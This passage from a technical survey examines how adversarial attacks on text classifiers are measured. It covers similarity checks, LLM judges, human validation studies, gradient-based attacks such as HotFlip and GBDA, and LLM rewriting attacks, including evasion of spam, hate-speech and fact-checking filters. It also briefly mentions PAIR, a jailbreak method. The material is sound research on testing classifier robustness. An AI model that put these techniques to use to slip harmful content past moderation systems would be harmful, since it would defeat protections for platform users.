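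BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model represents each token as a vector that depends on its context. For each token in the original, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the rewrite, and it averages these similarities to get recall, $R$. Doing the same from the rewrite to the original gives precision, $P$. The usual summary is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Because the similarity score is an average over tokens, a single word that changes the label has little effect on it. Suppose that "not" is added to a 40-word review. The other tokens have a similarity of 0.98 to their counterparts, while "not" has no counterpart and reaches only 0.6. Recall is then 0.98 and precision is about 0.97, which gives the review and its near-opposite a score of about 0.975.

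A sentence encoder turns each text into a single vector, and the check measures the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. This allows for complete rewording, but the vectors largely reflect topic, so "The acting is good" and "The acting is not good" can score as similar because both judge the acting, even though their labels are opposite.

Sultana and colleagues give two pairs of texts that show the problem. In the first, one sentence describes a project as "a complete success" and the other as "a complete failure". In the second, a spam message that asks people to call a number about a customer service announcement becomes a polite billing notice with the same number.

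| Pair | BERTScore | Sentence-encoder similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Success and failure | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Spam and politer spam | 0.83 | 0.29 |

On both measures, the opposites are closer together than the two versions of the spam message, so no threshold on either score could accept the spam pair and reject the opposites.

The same failure appears in averages over whole attacks. Zhou and colleagues compared five word-swapping attacks whose successful texts had average BERTScores between 94.7 and 96.0 out of 100. After people removed the texts that changed the meaning, success rates ranged from 11.7% to 45.2%. BAE, the attack with the lowest rate, had the highest sentence-encoder similarity of the five.

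### Raising the threshold

A stricter threshold removes some of the bad rewrites. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that a change preserved the meaning, and proposed that an attack's changes should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an older attack called GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. The researchers then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 for the whole text, and added a grammar checker.

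| Reviews | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (single sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

A stricter threshold also rejects some valid rewrites, and the experiment did not count how many. The fall of 71 to 88 points therefore does not mean that 71% to 88% of the original successes were invalid.

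The word-level threshold had a larger effect than the whole-text threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word-level threshold, attack success on the three sets of reviews rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the whole-text threshold raised it to between 23% and 45%. The word-level check uses embeddings built to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart, so it can catch "good" being replaced with "bad". But it needs a list of one-for-one word swaps, which a language model doesn't provide when it rewrites a whole sentence. Of the two checks, only the weaker whole-text one can be applied to such rewrites.

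Different thresholds can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often (95.0% to 91.1% under loose constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% under strict ones) but needed over 40 times as many queries.

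Zhou and colleagues tried replacing similarity scores with a small trained language model, AVLLM. To build it, they produced about 13,000 altered texts with three word-swapping attacks and had GPT-4 rate each text's consistency with the original from 1 to 5 and explain the rating. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to do the same. An attack can run AVLLM before each query and discard poor candidates, so the search moves on to other words.

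The table shows averages for four attacks on film-review sentences. The third column counts only the successes that GPT-4 considered consistent with the original.

| Added check | Reported success | Success after GPT-4's check | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond each attack's own | 86.2% | 25.6% | 2.9 |
| Sentence encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| BERTScore, at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% | 8.1 |
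| AVLLM, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% | 34.1 |
| AVLLM, at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% | 64.9 |

Requiring a BERTScore of 0.95 cut valid successes from 25.6% to 9.1%, so the stricter threshold discarded many good rewrites and still let through more bad ones than good. Using AVLLM with a threshold of 3 raised valid successes because the attacks kept searching after a rejection. But the comparison is biased towards AVLLM, since GPT-4 both supplied its training scores and judged the results.

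### A language model as judge

A language model can detect that "not good" reverses the meaning of "good", which is a large advantage over a similarity score. GPT-4o, for example, gave Sultana and colleagues' success-and-failure pair 1 out of 10. The remaining problems come from the choice of cut-off, question and judge model.

AVLLM's scores matched human scores exactly in 86% of cases and came within one point in 99%. But a one-point difference on the five-point scale can greatly change how many successful attacks count as valid. When TextFooler attacked BERT on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, 51.6% of inputs yielded a successful attack that scored at least 2, but only 17.2% yielded one that scored at least 3.

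Sultana and colleagues got a similar result with Llama 3 70B, which rated pairs on a scale of 1 to 10 but never gave a 3, 4 or 5. Raising the required score from 5 to 7 lowered the success rate on spam text messages from 63% to 41%. With GPT-4o in every role, the same change made almost no difference.

Both of these judges measure similarity, which may not show whether the true label has changed. When GPT-4o attacked itself, its average similarity score was higher for hate speech (8.6) than for spam texts, toxic comments or false statements, even though the attack's instructions for hate speech told the rewriter to remove the offensive language. A tweet that rates a woman's looks with a slur describes the same event as a rewrite that replaces the slur with "this person", but they may not both be hate speech.

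Asking the judge for the label would be more direct, but the judge would then be another classifier. If it is the same model as the victim and has the same prompt, it will give the rewrite the same changed label, so every successful attack will count as invalid. If it is a different model, a disagreement shows only that one of the two is wrong.

*Truth or Twist* compares how closely different judge models match human labels. Five language models wrote counterfactual texts using the FIZLE and FLARE methods, which ask for small edits that reverse the label. Fifteen models judged the rewrites, and 90 native English speakers labelled samples of them. The best judges came from a different model family than the model that wrote the text and had no training on the task. They came closest to the human result about twice as often as they came furthest from it. Judges from a different family that had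 been trained on the task came furthest about twice as often as they came closest, although they were generally the most accurate on ordinary test items. They may have learned cues that hold in the dataset but not in edited texts.

Even the best judge differed from people by an average of 22.78%, and the direction of the error depended on the task. Llama 3 70B assigned the new label to about 86% of its own FIZLE rewrites of film reviews, while people assigned it to 42%. For sentence pairs written by Qwen2.5-7B, people judged that all the labels had changed, while the model classified only 56% as changed. Each human sample had 45 texts, so the 42% could be off by about 14 points, far less than the gap of about 44 points between people and Llama 3 70B.

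A judge that sees too many label changes undercounts the attack's valid successes because it rejects real mistakes by the victim classifier, and a judge that sees too few overcounts them by including invalid ones. The same kind of judge made both errors on different tasks, so researchers cannot apply one standard correction to the count. The people in the study also disagreed at times. Their kappa was 0.55, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

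### How repeated attempts select the check's mistakes

If 10% of rewrites change the true label and a check catches nine out of ten of these, then 1% of all rewrites have a new label and pass. Suppose an attacker draws 50 rewrites for each input and stops at the first one that passes the check and changes the prediction. Against a perfect classifier, the attack would report success on about 40% of inputs, and all of these successes would be invalid.

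When the victim classifier is imperfect, the share of apparent successes that are really missed label changes grows as the attempts continue. Suppose the victim has a real weakness on 20 of 100 inputs, and each draw on those 20 has a 5% chance of a valid success. On all 100 inputs, each draw also has a 1% chance of changing the true label in a way that the check misses and the victim correctly detects.

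| Draws per input | Reported successes | Valid successes | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 16.9 | 7.7 | 46% |
| 50 | 50.7 | 15.9 | 31% |

The attack soon succeeds on every input where the classifier has a real weakness. On the other 80 inputs, a rewrite can count as a success only if the check misses a change in the true label, and drawing more rewrites produces more of these errors.

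BAE can change a text's true label when it replaces a word. It hides the word and has a language model predict what could fill the gap. Zhou and colleagues note that "like" and "hate" are both good predictions for "I [blank] this movie". The version with "hate" passes the sentence encoder's check because the sentences are otherwise identical, and the attack keeps it because it changes the classifier's prediction.

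A check's error rate on ordinary pairs of texts is a poor guide to its error rate on an attack's final output. Bethany and colleagues had three annotators compare 200 claims with rewritten versions, then chose cut-offs of 0.61 for sentence-embedding similarity and 0.77 for BERTScore to let through as few bad pairs as possible. But those pairs were not attack outputs, and the attack had up to ten tries at each claim. The researchers also note that successful rewrites had average BERTScores of about 0.84 to 0.86, well above the threshold. This is weak evidence of validity, because no rewrite below 0.77 could count as a success.

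A second check that the attack never uses would expose much of this problem. It should make different mistakes from the first, and the most obvious choice is to have people label a random sample of the final texts.

### What human readers find

In the largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-swapping attacks against DistilBERT on film and business reviews. They then showed 378 people altered reviews that DistilBERT had misclassified, mixed with unaltered ones. Readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

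The 28% of altered texts with a different label include ordinary reading errors, since readers also disagreed with the published label on 11% of the originals. A rough correction is possible. Let $c$ be the share of altered texts whose label really changed, and suppose readers make errors at the same rate on all texts. They then match the old label when they read an unchanged text correctly or misread a changed one:

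$$0.719 = 0.888(1 - c) + 0.112c.$$

This gives a $c$ of about 22%. If altered texts are harder to read, the true share is lower.

The average hides large differences between attacks. The table compares four of them with the results from Zhou and colleagues, whose judges assessed whether the meaning was unchanged. Both columns show shares of the successful texts.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Judges found the meaning kept (Zhou and colleagues) |
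|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55% | 12% |
| PWWS | 75% | 33% |
| Fast Genetic Attack | 84% | 31% |
| TextFooler | 86% | 18% |

Readers labelled the sentiment of TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as that of unaltered reviews, but judges found that fewer than one in five kept the original meaning. Part of this gap may arise because the studies used different texts and attacked different classifiers. Most of it probably arises because keeping the sentiment is easier than keeping the meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which clearly changes the meaning. Many less drastic swaps damage a sentence but leave the reviewer's verdict clear. For testing whether the classifier got the sentiment wrong, the readers' labels are the right measure, and the judges' figures greatly understate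 how often the attack succeeds.

BAE does badly on both measures. Its 55% is close to what readers would get by guessing between two labels, so some of its texts may now express the opposite opinion and others may no longer express one.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. *SemAttack* (2022) reports that people labelled Yelp reviews altered by its attack with 93.9% accuracy, only 2% lower than for unaltered reviews. The test used 50 texts of each kind, so the real difference could be close to ten points. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that over 80% of the automatically generated texts that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with 58% of those written by people. People choose words more freely than a synonym program does, and a language model that rewrites whole sentences has even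 more freedom.

Stricter rules exclude far more texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) presents AdvGLUE, the fixed test set that PromptAttack's developers used for comparison. Five annotators labelled each candidate, and a text was kept only if at least four agreed and their majority label matched the original. This filtering removed an average of 86% of candidates on SST-2, and it removed 96% on another of the test sets. Many of the discarded texts may have kept their label for most readers, because a text was excluded even if annotators voted three to two for the original label. This rule is sensible for a test set, where each item needs a secure answer, but the discard rate is not an estimate of how often attacks change the label.

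The way the question is put to human readers also affects their answers. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes to any pair that differs by a few words. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu and colleagues asked about the sentiment of the altered text without showing the original, so that readers could not carry over the original's label. They also offered "cannot tell" as an answer, which separates a lost opinion from a reversed one. They concluded that the attacks they tested partly "cheat" by flipping the sentiment.

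### How well researchers have checked language-model rewrites

Almost all of this human evidence concerns attacks that swap words. There is much less evidence on rewriting by language models, and the main studies of feedback loops do not report what share of successful attacks kept the true label.

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT, an attack that assembles small edits from a language model's rephrasings. Two linguists compared its successful texts with those of the best competing attack, usually a version of BERT-ATTACK, without knowing which was which. Where they made a clear choice, they judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better in 64% of cases for propaganda, 66% for fact-checking, 69% for rumours and 75% for partisan news. When both linguists made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

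This is good evidence that TREPAT distorts texts less than its competitors, but it does not show how often TREPAT's texts are valid. The linguists could prefer one of two rewrites even if both had changed the claim, and the guidelines encouraged them to choose even when the difference was small. In one example, the competing rewrite was easy to beat because BERT-ATTACK had replaced the name of the Guardian newspaper with "forward".

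Bethany and colleagues did not have people rate the outputs of their attack on fact-checkers. They acknowledge that having GPT-4o judge its own rewrites could bias the result, and they rely on the two similarity scores as independent checks. Their three annotators reached a kappa of only 0.61 when judging whether pairs had the same meaning, so the question is hard for people too.

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and more often contained words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues regard such changes as stylistic, but these additions can change whether a claim is true. Suppose a senator voted for a bill but a newspaper mistakenly reported a vote against it. Adding "reportedly" to the false claim that the senator voted against the bill would make it true. The added word would barely change either similarity score, and a judge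 could reasonably decide that the central assertion was the same. It is unknown how many of the successes depend on such hedges, but human labels for a hundred of them would give a good estimate.

Sultana and colleagues inspected their rewrites by hand but don't report counts. Besides the spam fragments that Llama's judge had accepted, they found that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments had often become less aggressive. Rewrites of false statements sometimes added fictional details and still got high similarity scores. In one of the paper's examples, the original blames a congressman for a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company, while the rewrite says only that he supported the guarantee, a different claim that could be true even if the original is false.

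Language models tend to soften hostile text even when not instructed to. Przybyła and colleagues observed that theirs often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, most of which TREPAT's filter removed because they differed too much from the original. A rewriter that does this will often change the true label in tasks where the label depends on hostility. The high success rates on hate speech are therefore among the least reliable in the literature.

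Some of those successes could still be real errors. Sultana and colleagues found that a widely available classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.966 out of 1 to a sentence advising people not to use a particular insult. If classifiers rely that heavily on single words, removing the insult from a hostile comment could make the classifier miss hostility that is still obvious to a reader. A reader has to label each rewrite to separate these cases from the harmless ones.

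### When a softened text still serves the attacker

Someone who evades a filter usually has a goal beyond fooling the classifier. A spammer wants people to call a number, and the politer billing notice may achieve that better than the original did. Sultana and colleagues therefore argue that an attack with low similarity to the original is not always a failure, and that attackers could adapt the judge's instructions to their own goals. A platform that worries about fraud should count the billing notice as a successful attack, whatever its BERTScore.

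The argument is weaker where the attacker's purpose depends on the quality that the label describes. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, relay the point that someone evading an offensive-content filter doesn't need to hide the changes from readers but must still convey the offensive meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise count hate speech that nobody perceives as hateful as a failed attack. If a rewritten comment is no longer abusive, a moderation system that lets it through has classified it correctly.

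For some purposes, a rewrite must also avoid making readers suspicious. A phishing email, for example, has to look as if a person or a company wrote it. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues recognized 60% of the altered texts as computer-altered, so many texts with the right label could still fail to deceive anyone. Tonni and colleagues collected ratings of how suspicious texts seemed, separately from judgments about their meaning.

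Evaluators can distinguish these results by recording, for each rewrite, whether the prediction changed, whether the true label stayed the same and whether the text would still do what the attacker wants. Of the 60 reported successes, 36 were valid. Suppose that ten of the 24 texts with a new label still serve the attacker, such as comments whose open insults have become insinuations, and that six of the 36 valid ones do not, because the rewriter replaced the phone numbers in spam messages with placeholders. The classifier then made 36 mistakes, while the attacker has 40 useful texts.

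Sultana and colleagues found such placeholders in many of their spam rewrites and note that an attacker could put the real details back by hand. But the restored phone number or link may cause the classifier to flag the message as spam, so the attacker would have to submit the completed message to the classifier again.

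## Gradient-based attacks and how LLM rewriting compares with them

In the rewriting attacks described so far, the attacker learns about the victim classifier by submitting finished texts to it. An attacker who can read the victim's weights can also calculate, before submitting anything, which changes are likely to mislead it most. Researchers first did this with images and then adapted it to text.

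### Moving a word's embedding

A gradient-based attack starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly a classifier's output fits the correct label. The loss is often the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label. If a positive review gets a probability of 0.98 for "positive", the loss is 0.02, and if it gets 0.10, the loss is 2.3. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

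The gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to a token's embedding $e$, written $\nabla_e L$, has one entry for each number in the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. If the embedding moves by a small vector $d$, the loss changes by about $d \cdot \nabla_e L$, the sum of each coordinate's move times its gradient entry.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but this example uses two. Suppose the word "happy" in the review "The plot is thin, but I left the cinema happy" has the embedding (1.0, 2.0), and the gradient of the loss there is (0.5, −1.0). To raise the loss, the attacker would increase the embedding's first coordinate and decrease its second.

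FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images in 2014, moves every coordinate by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$e' = e + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L).$$

With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, "happy" moves to (1.1, 1.9), and the loss rises by about 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. PGD, or projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

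$$e_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big[e_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L(e_t))\big].$$

If a coordinate has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value, $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to that limit. Researchers call the set of permitted vectors a ball, whatever its shape. PGD usually finds more harmful points than FGSM because the best direction can change between steps.

Neither method produces text, because the calculated vector almost never matches that of any of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's standard vocabulary. Replacing it with the nearest real token can undo the attack or produce nonsense. Suppose the closest alternatives to "happy" are "glad" at (1.4, 1.7), "cheerful" at (0.8, 2.1) and "parcel" at (2.2, 0.8). The token nearest to (1.1, 1.9) is still "happy", so the text doesn't change. With $\epsilon$ = 1, the vector moves to (2.0, 1.0), and the nearest token is "parcel", which makes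 no sense in the review.

Xu and colleagues tested two attacks that combine fast gradient steps with this repair, and both tended to produce what they call "word salad". A BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English sentences rated some of this output as very acceptable, which shows that it is a weak check on validity.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

HotFlip, an attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, avoids the problem by considering only real tokens. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ moves the embedding by $e_b - e_a$, so the estimated change in the loss is

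$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_a} L.$$

The table applies this to "happy", with the same invented embeddings and one more candidate, "sad".

| Replacement | Embedding | Move from "happy" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | (0.8, 2.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.2 |
| glad | (1.4, 1.7) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 |
| parcel | (2.2, 0.8) | (1.2, −1.2) | 1.8 |
| sad | (1.4, −1.0) | (0.4, −3.0) | 3.2 |

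"Sad" has the highest estimate because the classifier has learned that people who leave a cinema sad often disliked the film. The loss compares the prediction with the original label, so in a good classifier the gradient gives high estimates to words that change the true label. A gradient attack therefore needs a separate rule to exclude such words, just as an LLM rewriter needs an instruction to keep the meaning.

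The estimate also assumes that the loss changes linearly, which becomes less accurate over longer moves, such as from "happy" to "sad". An attacker can run the classifier on the most promising swaps to measure their actual effect.

The great advantage of gradients is the ability to compare many swaps at once. If each of the review's ten words is one token, BERT's vocabulary allows about 305,000 single swaps, and one gradient calculation can rank them all. An attack that relies on the classifier's scores would need a query for each swap it tested.

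Xu and colleagues ran HotFlip and the score-based TextFooler on the same sentiment classifiers. On single sentences from film reviews, changing one word lowered accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1% with HotFlip and to 49.9% with TextFooler. On business reviews, with the same number of words changed, TextFooler lowered accuracy more on reviews of up to 50 words (10 points against 4), while HotFlip lowered it more on reviews of up to 200 words (7 points against 4). TextFooler's replacements had to pass similarity checks, so some of HotFlip's lead on film reviews may come from its looser rules for replacing words.

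One classifier in that study, a convolutional network, stayed about 87% accurate on the shorter business reviews no matter how the researchers tuned TextFooler. HotFlip cut its accuracy by about 13 points with a single-word change. A test that used only TextFooler would have made this classifier look very robust.

### Searching over mixtures of words

HotFlip estimates one swap at a time, so it can miss swaps that work only together. GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack, adjusts every position at once. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, store a score for every possible token at every position. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, this makes a table $\Theta$ with $n \times V$ entries. The attack then works as follows:

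1. It sets the scores so that they strongly favour the original tokens.
2. It adds random noise to the scores and converts those at each position into proportions, such as 70% "happy", 20% "glad" and 10% "sad".
3. It gives the classifier a mixture of the embeddings in those proportions. With the embeddings above, the mixture is (1.12, 1.64).
4. It calculates how the loss depends on the scores, and adjusts them to raise it. It repeats this 100 times, with ten noisy versions of the text each time.
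5. It draws real texts from the final probabilities until the victim misclassifies one, with a limit of 100 draws.

GBDA can follow a gradient because the proportions can change by tiny amounts, even though the tokens cannot. Its objective also penalizes sentences to which a language model assigns low probability and sentences with a low BERTScore. These penalties can guide GBDA's search, whereas TextFooler can use similarity only to accept or reject a replacement.

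With full access to BERT, GBDA lowered its accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews and from 93.0% to 3.0% on long film reviews. Some of the outputs counted as errors may not be mistakes by the classifier. One of the paper's examples is a science story about a predicted doubling in the number of personal computers. GBDA changes "computers" to "consumers" and "Market" to "Index". GPT-2 then labels the story as business news, and many readers would probably agree.

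GBDA can only replace tokens one for one, so it cannot add a word or reorder a sentence. It can also choose tokens that change when the output is converted to text and tokenized again. In an example from Guo and colleagues, "jui" and "cy" would become "juic" and "y". This happened to about 2% of tokens, and the researchers measured accuracy on the retokenized text.

DILMA, the attack by Fursov and colleagues, applies gradients to a language model instead of a table of scores. The gradients come from its substitute classifier, an older type of network called an LSTM, which the researchers trained on half of the data. The attack minimises

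$$-\log(1 - C_y(x')),$$

where $C_y(x')$ is the substitute's probability for the original label. One version adds a penalty based on a network that estimates how many words have changed, because an exact count would have no useful gradient.

Access to gradients does not determine how strong an attack is. DILMA and HotFlip both use gradients, but on SST-2 DILMA scored 0.190 for success per changed word, while HotFlip scored 0.023. PWWS, which swaps synonyms and uses no gradients, scored 0.156. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, PWWS scored highest at 0.102, followed by DILMA at 0.045 and HotFlip at 0.034.

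### Relaxation temperature and sampling temperature

Both GBDA and DILMA have a setting called temperature in their mixing step. GBDA calculates the proportion of token $j$ at position $i$ as

$$\pi_{ij} = \frac{e^{(\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T}}{\sum_v e^{(\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T}},$$

where $g_{ij}$ is random noise from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. The formula resembles the one for a rewriter's sampling temperature, but $T$ has a different effect.

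In the earlier example, "happy", "cheerful" and "relieved" have scores of 4, 2 and 1. As a rewriter's sampling temperature approaches zero, it writes "happy" every time. As GBDA's $T$ approaches zero, each mixture shrinks to a single token, but which token depends on the noise. It is "happy" in 84% of cases, "cheerful" in 11% and "relieved" in 4%, the same as in ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.

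GBDA's $T$ therefore controls how blended the mixtures are during the search. At high values, the gradients are smooth but the inputs resemble no real text. Lowering $T$ makes the inputs more realistic but the gradients harder to follow. GBDA samples its final texts in the ordinary way. DILMA gives its substitute classifier real tokens and uses the smooth formula only to calculate gradients. It also has an ordinary sampling temperature, so a paper's "temperature of 0.5" may refer to either setting, and the two are not comparable.

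### How the two families differ

| | Gradient-guided swaps | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights of the victim or of a substitute | Labels, sometimes scores |
| Permitted changes | Mostly one token for another | Any wording, order or length |
| Search | Ranks a vast number of small changes | Tests a few complete texts |
| Fluency | Needs a penalty or a filter | Usually good without one |
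| Main cost | Gradient calculations for each text | Calls to language models |
| Typical label change | One word reverses or shifts the meaning | The rewriter softens, adds or drops a claim |

Gradient-based attacks and LLM rewriting overlap. DILMA uses gradients to steer a language model, and the counterfactual method ZeroCF can use them to pick the important words it lists in its prompt.

Query counts leave out much of the computation in a gradient attack. GBDA evaluates 1,000 mixtures (100 rounds of ten) before it samples any text, while the rewriting attacks with feedback stop after 8 to 50 queries. Guo and colleagues report about 20 seconds per text for GBDA, and Bethany and colleagues report 45 to 90 seconds per claim for LLM rewriting. The two groups used different hardware and attacked very different classifiers, so these times show only that neither kind of attack is prohibitively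 slow.

Gradient attacks can also work without access to the victim model's weights. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues adjusted GBDA's scores on GPT-2 and submitted up to 1,000 of the resulting texts to BERT, which returned only labels. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | BERT's output | AG News | Yelp | Long film reviews |
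|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA through GPT-2 | Label | 8.8% (107) | 2.6% (43) | 8.5% (116) |
| BERT-ATTACK | Score | 10.6% (213) | 5.1% (273) | 11.4% (454) |
| TextFooler | Score | 12.6% (357) | 6.6% (743) | 13.6% (1,134) |
| BAE | Score | 13.0% (419) | 12.0% (434) | 24.0% (592) |

GBDA lowered accuracy the most and used the fewest queries, although the query counts exclude its computation on GPT-2. The attacker also needs a GPT-2 classifier trained for the same task. On the long film reviews, the same approach lowered the accuracy of three other models to between 12% and 17%.

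GBDA's texts transferred better to other classifiers when the researchers weakened the penalty for low similarity to the original text. As with DyDec's rewrites, some of GBDA's texts may have succeeded on several classifiers only because their true label had changed.

### Why neither success rate bounds the other

A threat model defines what attackers can see and which changes they can make. $S(x)$ is the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for $x$. A classifier is robust on $x$ if it gives the right answer for everything in $S(x)$. If a larger set $S'(x)$ contains all of $S(x)$, a classifier that is robust to $S'(x)$ is also robust to $S(x)$.

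Neither a small embedding ball nor a set of paraphrases contains the other. Almost none of the vectors in the ball correspond to text. A paraphrase such as "There was hardly any story, yet I came out smiling" differs from the original at almost every position, so it lies far outside the ball. PGD might therefore succeed on 90 of 100 reviews when no paraphrase succeeds on any of them, or paraphrases might succeed on reviews where PGD fails.

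In the two-dimensional example, a ball with $\epsilon$ = 0.1 around "happy" contains no other token. If this holds at every position, the original is the only real text inside the limit. Even a proof that the classifier is robust within the ball would then guarantee nothing about altered reviews. A larger ball could contain other real tokens, but some of them might change the label.

Token swaps are closer to paraphrasing than movements within a ball are. If HotFlip replaces one word and the true label stays the same, a rewriter could have written the resulting text too. So if HotFlip fools the classifier on 20 of 100 reviews, and people confirm that the true labels of those 20 are unchanged, at least 20 of the reviews are vulnerable to an attacker who may reword freely. The unchecked success rates that most papers report do not support this conclusion, because some of the swaps will have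 changed the true label.

### From small movements to paraphrases

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) connects the two kinds of search mathematically. It uses a reference embedding model to measure how far the meaning has moved, and the victim's own embedding model, which produces the vector that determines the label. The attacker wants a change that is small by the reference model's measure but moves the victim's vector a long way.

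Let $u$ describe a small change to a text in continuous coordinates. Near the original, the squared distance moved is about $u^\top B u$ in the reference model and $u^\top A u$ in the victim's, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ come from gradients. If the change may move the reference vector by at most $\eta$, the victim's vector can move by at most $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, where

$$\lambda^* = \max_u \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}.$$

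$\lambda^*$ is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the two matrices. Suppose a rewrite can make two independent kinds of change, reordering and synonym replacement. One unit of reordering moves the reference vector by 1 and the victim's vector by 3, while one unit of synonym replacement moves the reference vector by 2 and the victim's by 1. The ratios of victim movement to reference movement are 3 and 0.5, so $\lambda^*$ is the square of the larger, 3² = 9. If the reference vector can move by at most $\eta$ = 0.1, reordering can move the victim's vector by up to 0.3 and synonym replacement by up to 0.05.

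A long move changes the label only if it goes towards the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away and lies in the direction in which synonyms move the vector. The attack then fails, because reordering moves the vector far enough but in an irrelevant direction, and synonyms do not move it far enough. The general condition for a changed label is

$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w} > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance to the boundary and $\Sigma_w$ is the counterpart of $\lambda^*$ that counts only movement towards it.

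The researchers tested this on FinBERT, a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of financial news. $\lambda^*$ was typically about 110 times as large as $\Sigma_w$ when they calculated gradients through mixtures of tokens, and about 30 times as large when they used actual paraphrases. Most of the movement available to an attacker was therefore in directions that hardly affected the label.

They then compared the theory with a search through up to 40 paraphrases for each of 185 sentences. At the largest permitted distance, the formula predicted that about 97% of the sentences were vulnerable. Four randomly chosen paraphrases changed the label for about 11% of sentences, 25 changed it for 31%, and the full set changed it for 39%. The success rate was still rising when every paraphrase had been tried.

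The formula assumes that the victim's response changes in a straight line with distance, but the response levels off over longer distances, so the formula predicts too many changed labels. The 58-point gap therefore does not measure how many weaknesses the search missed. The formula is much better at ranking sentences by vulnerability. Given one sentence with a successful paraphrase within a typical distance and one without, it picked out the vulnerable one 91% of the time.

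Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out that a complete search would need candidates spaced closely enough that every permitted change is near one of them. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of independent ways to alter the text. With 32 such ways, as in their main calculations, halving the spacing multiplies the number of candidates by about 4 billion.

They conclude that a successful attack proves a weakness while a failed one proves little. But a success doesn't always prove a weakness, because their search requires the paraphrase to be close to the original in the reference model, and close texts can have different labels. A failure proves little for any attack discussed here. PGD can stop at a point where the gradient doesn't help, HotFlip's estimates can be wrong, and a rewriter may never write the phrase that would have worked. If an attack fails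 on all of 100 randomly chosen texts, one can be 95% confident that the same attack would succeed on fewer than about 3% of similar texts, but a better attack might succeed on many more.

### A direct test on image descriptions

The clearest recent comparison on the same target models and data comes from a related task. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on models that take a picture and a question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert, and mark the part of the picture that answers it. An attack reworded the question, and it succeeded if the overlap between the marked area and the correct one fell by at least 10% and an automatic filter accepted the new question as a valid paraphrase.

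The researchers tested four attacks on six models, with 300 questions from each of two datasets. GBDA used gradients. One rewriting attack prompted Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, for a paraphrase. In PAIR, a method first developed for jailbreaking chat models, the same model revised its attempts using feedback.

SPARTA, the paper's own attack, turns the whole question into one vector, samples nearby points and converts each back into a sentence. It then moves towards the points whose sentences did the most damage. Because every point decodes to some text, SPARTA avoids the problem of vectors that match no word. It also needs no gradients from the victim model. The table gives the range of success rates across the six models.

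| Attack | LLMSeg-40k | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 1.7–8.4% | 4.9–14.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, plain paraphrase | 18.5–25.1% | 16.6–24.9% |
| PAIR with Qwen3-32B | 14.0–29.5% | 19.9–31.8% |
| SPARTA | 23.9–44.5% | 23.1–40.8% |

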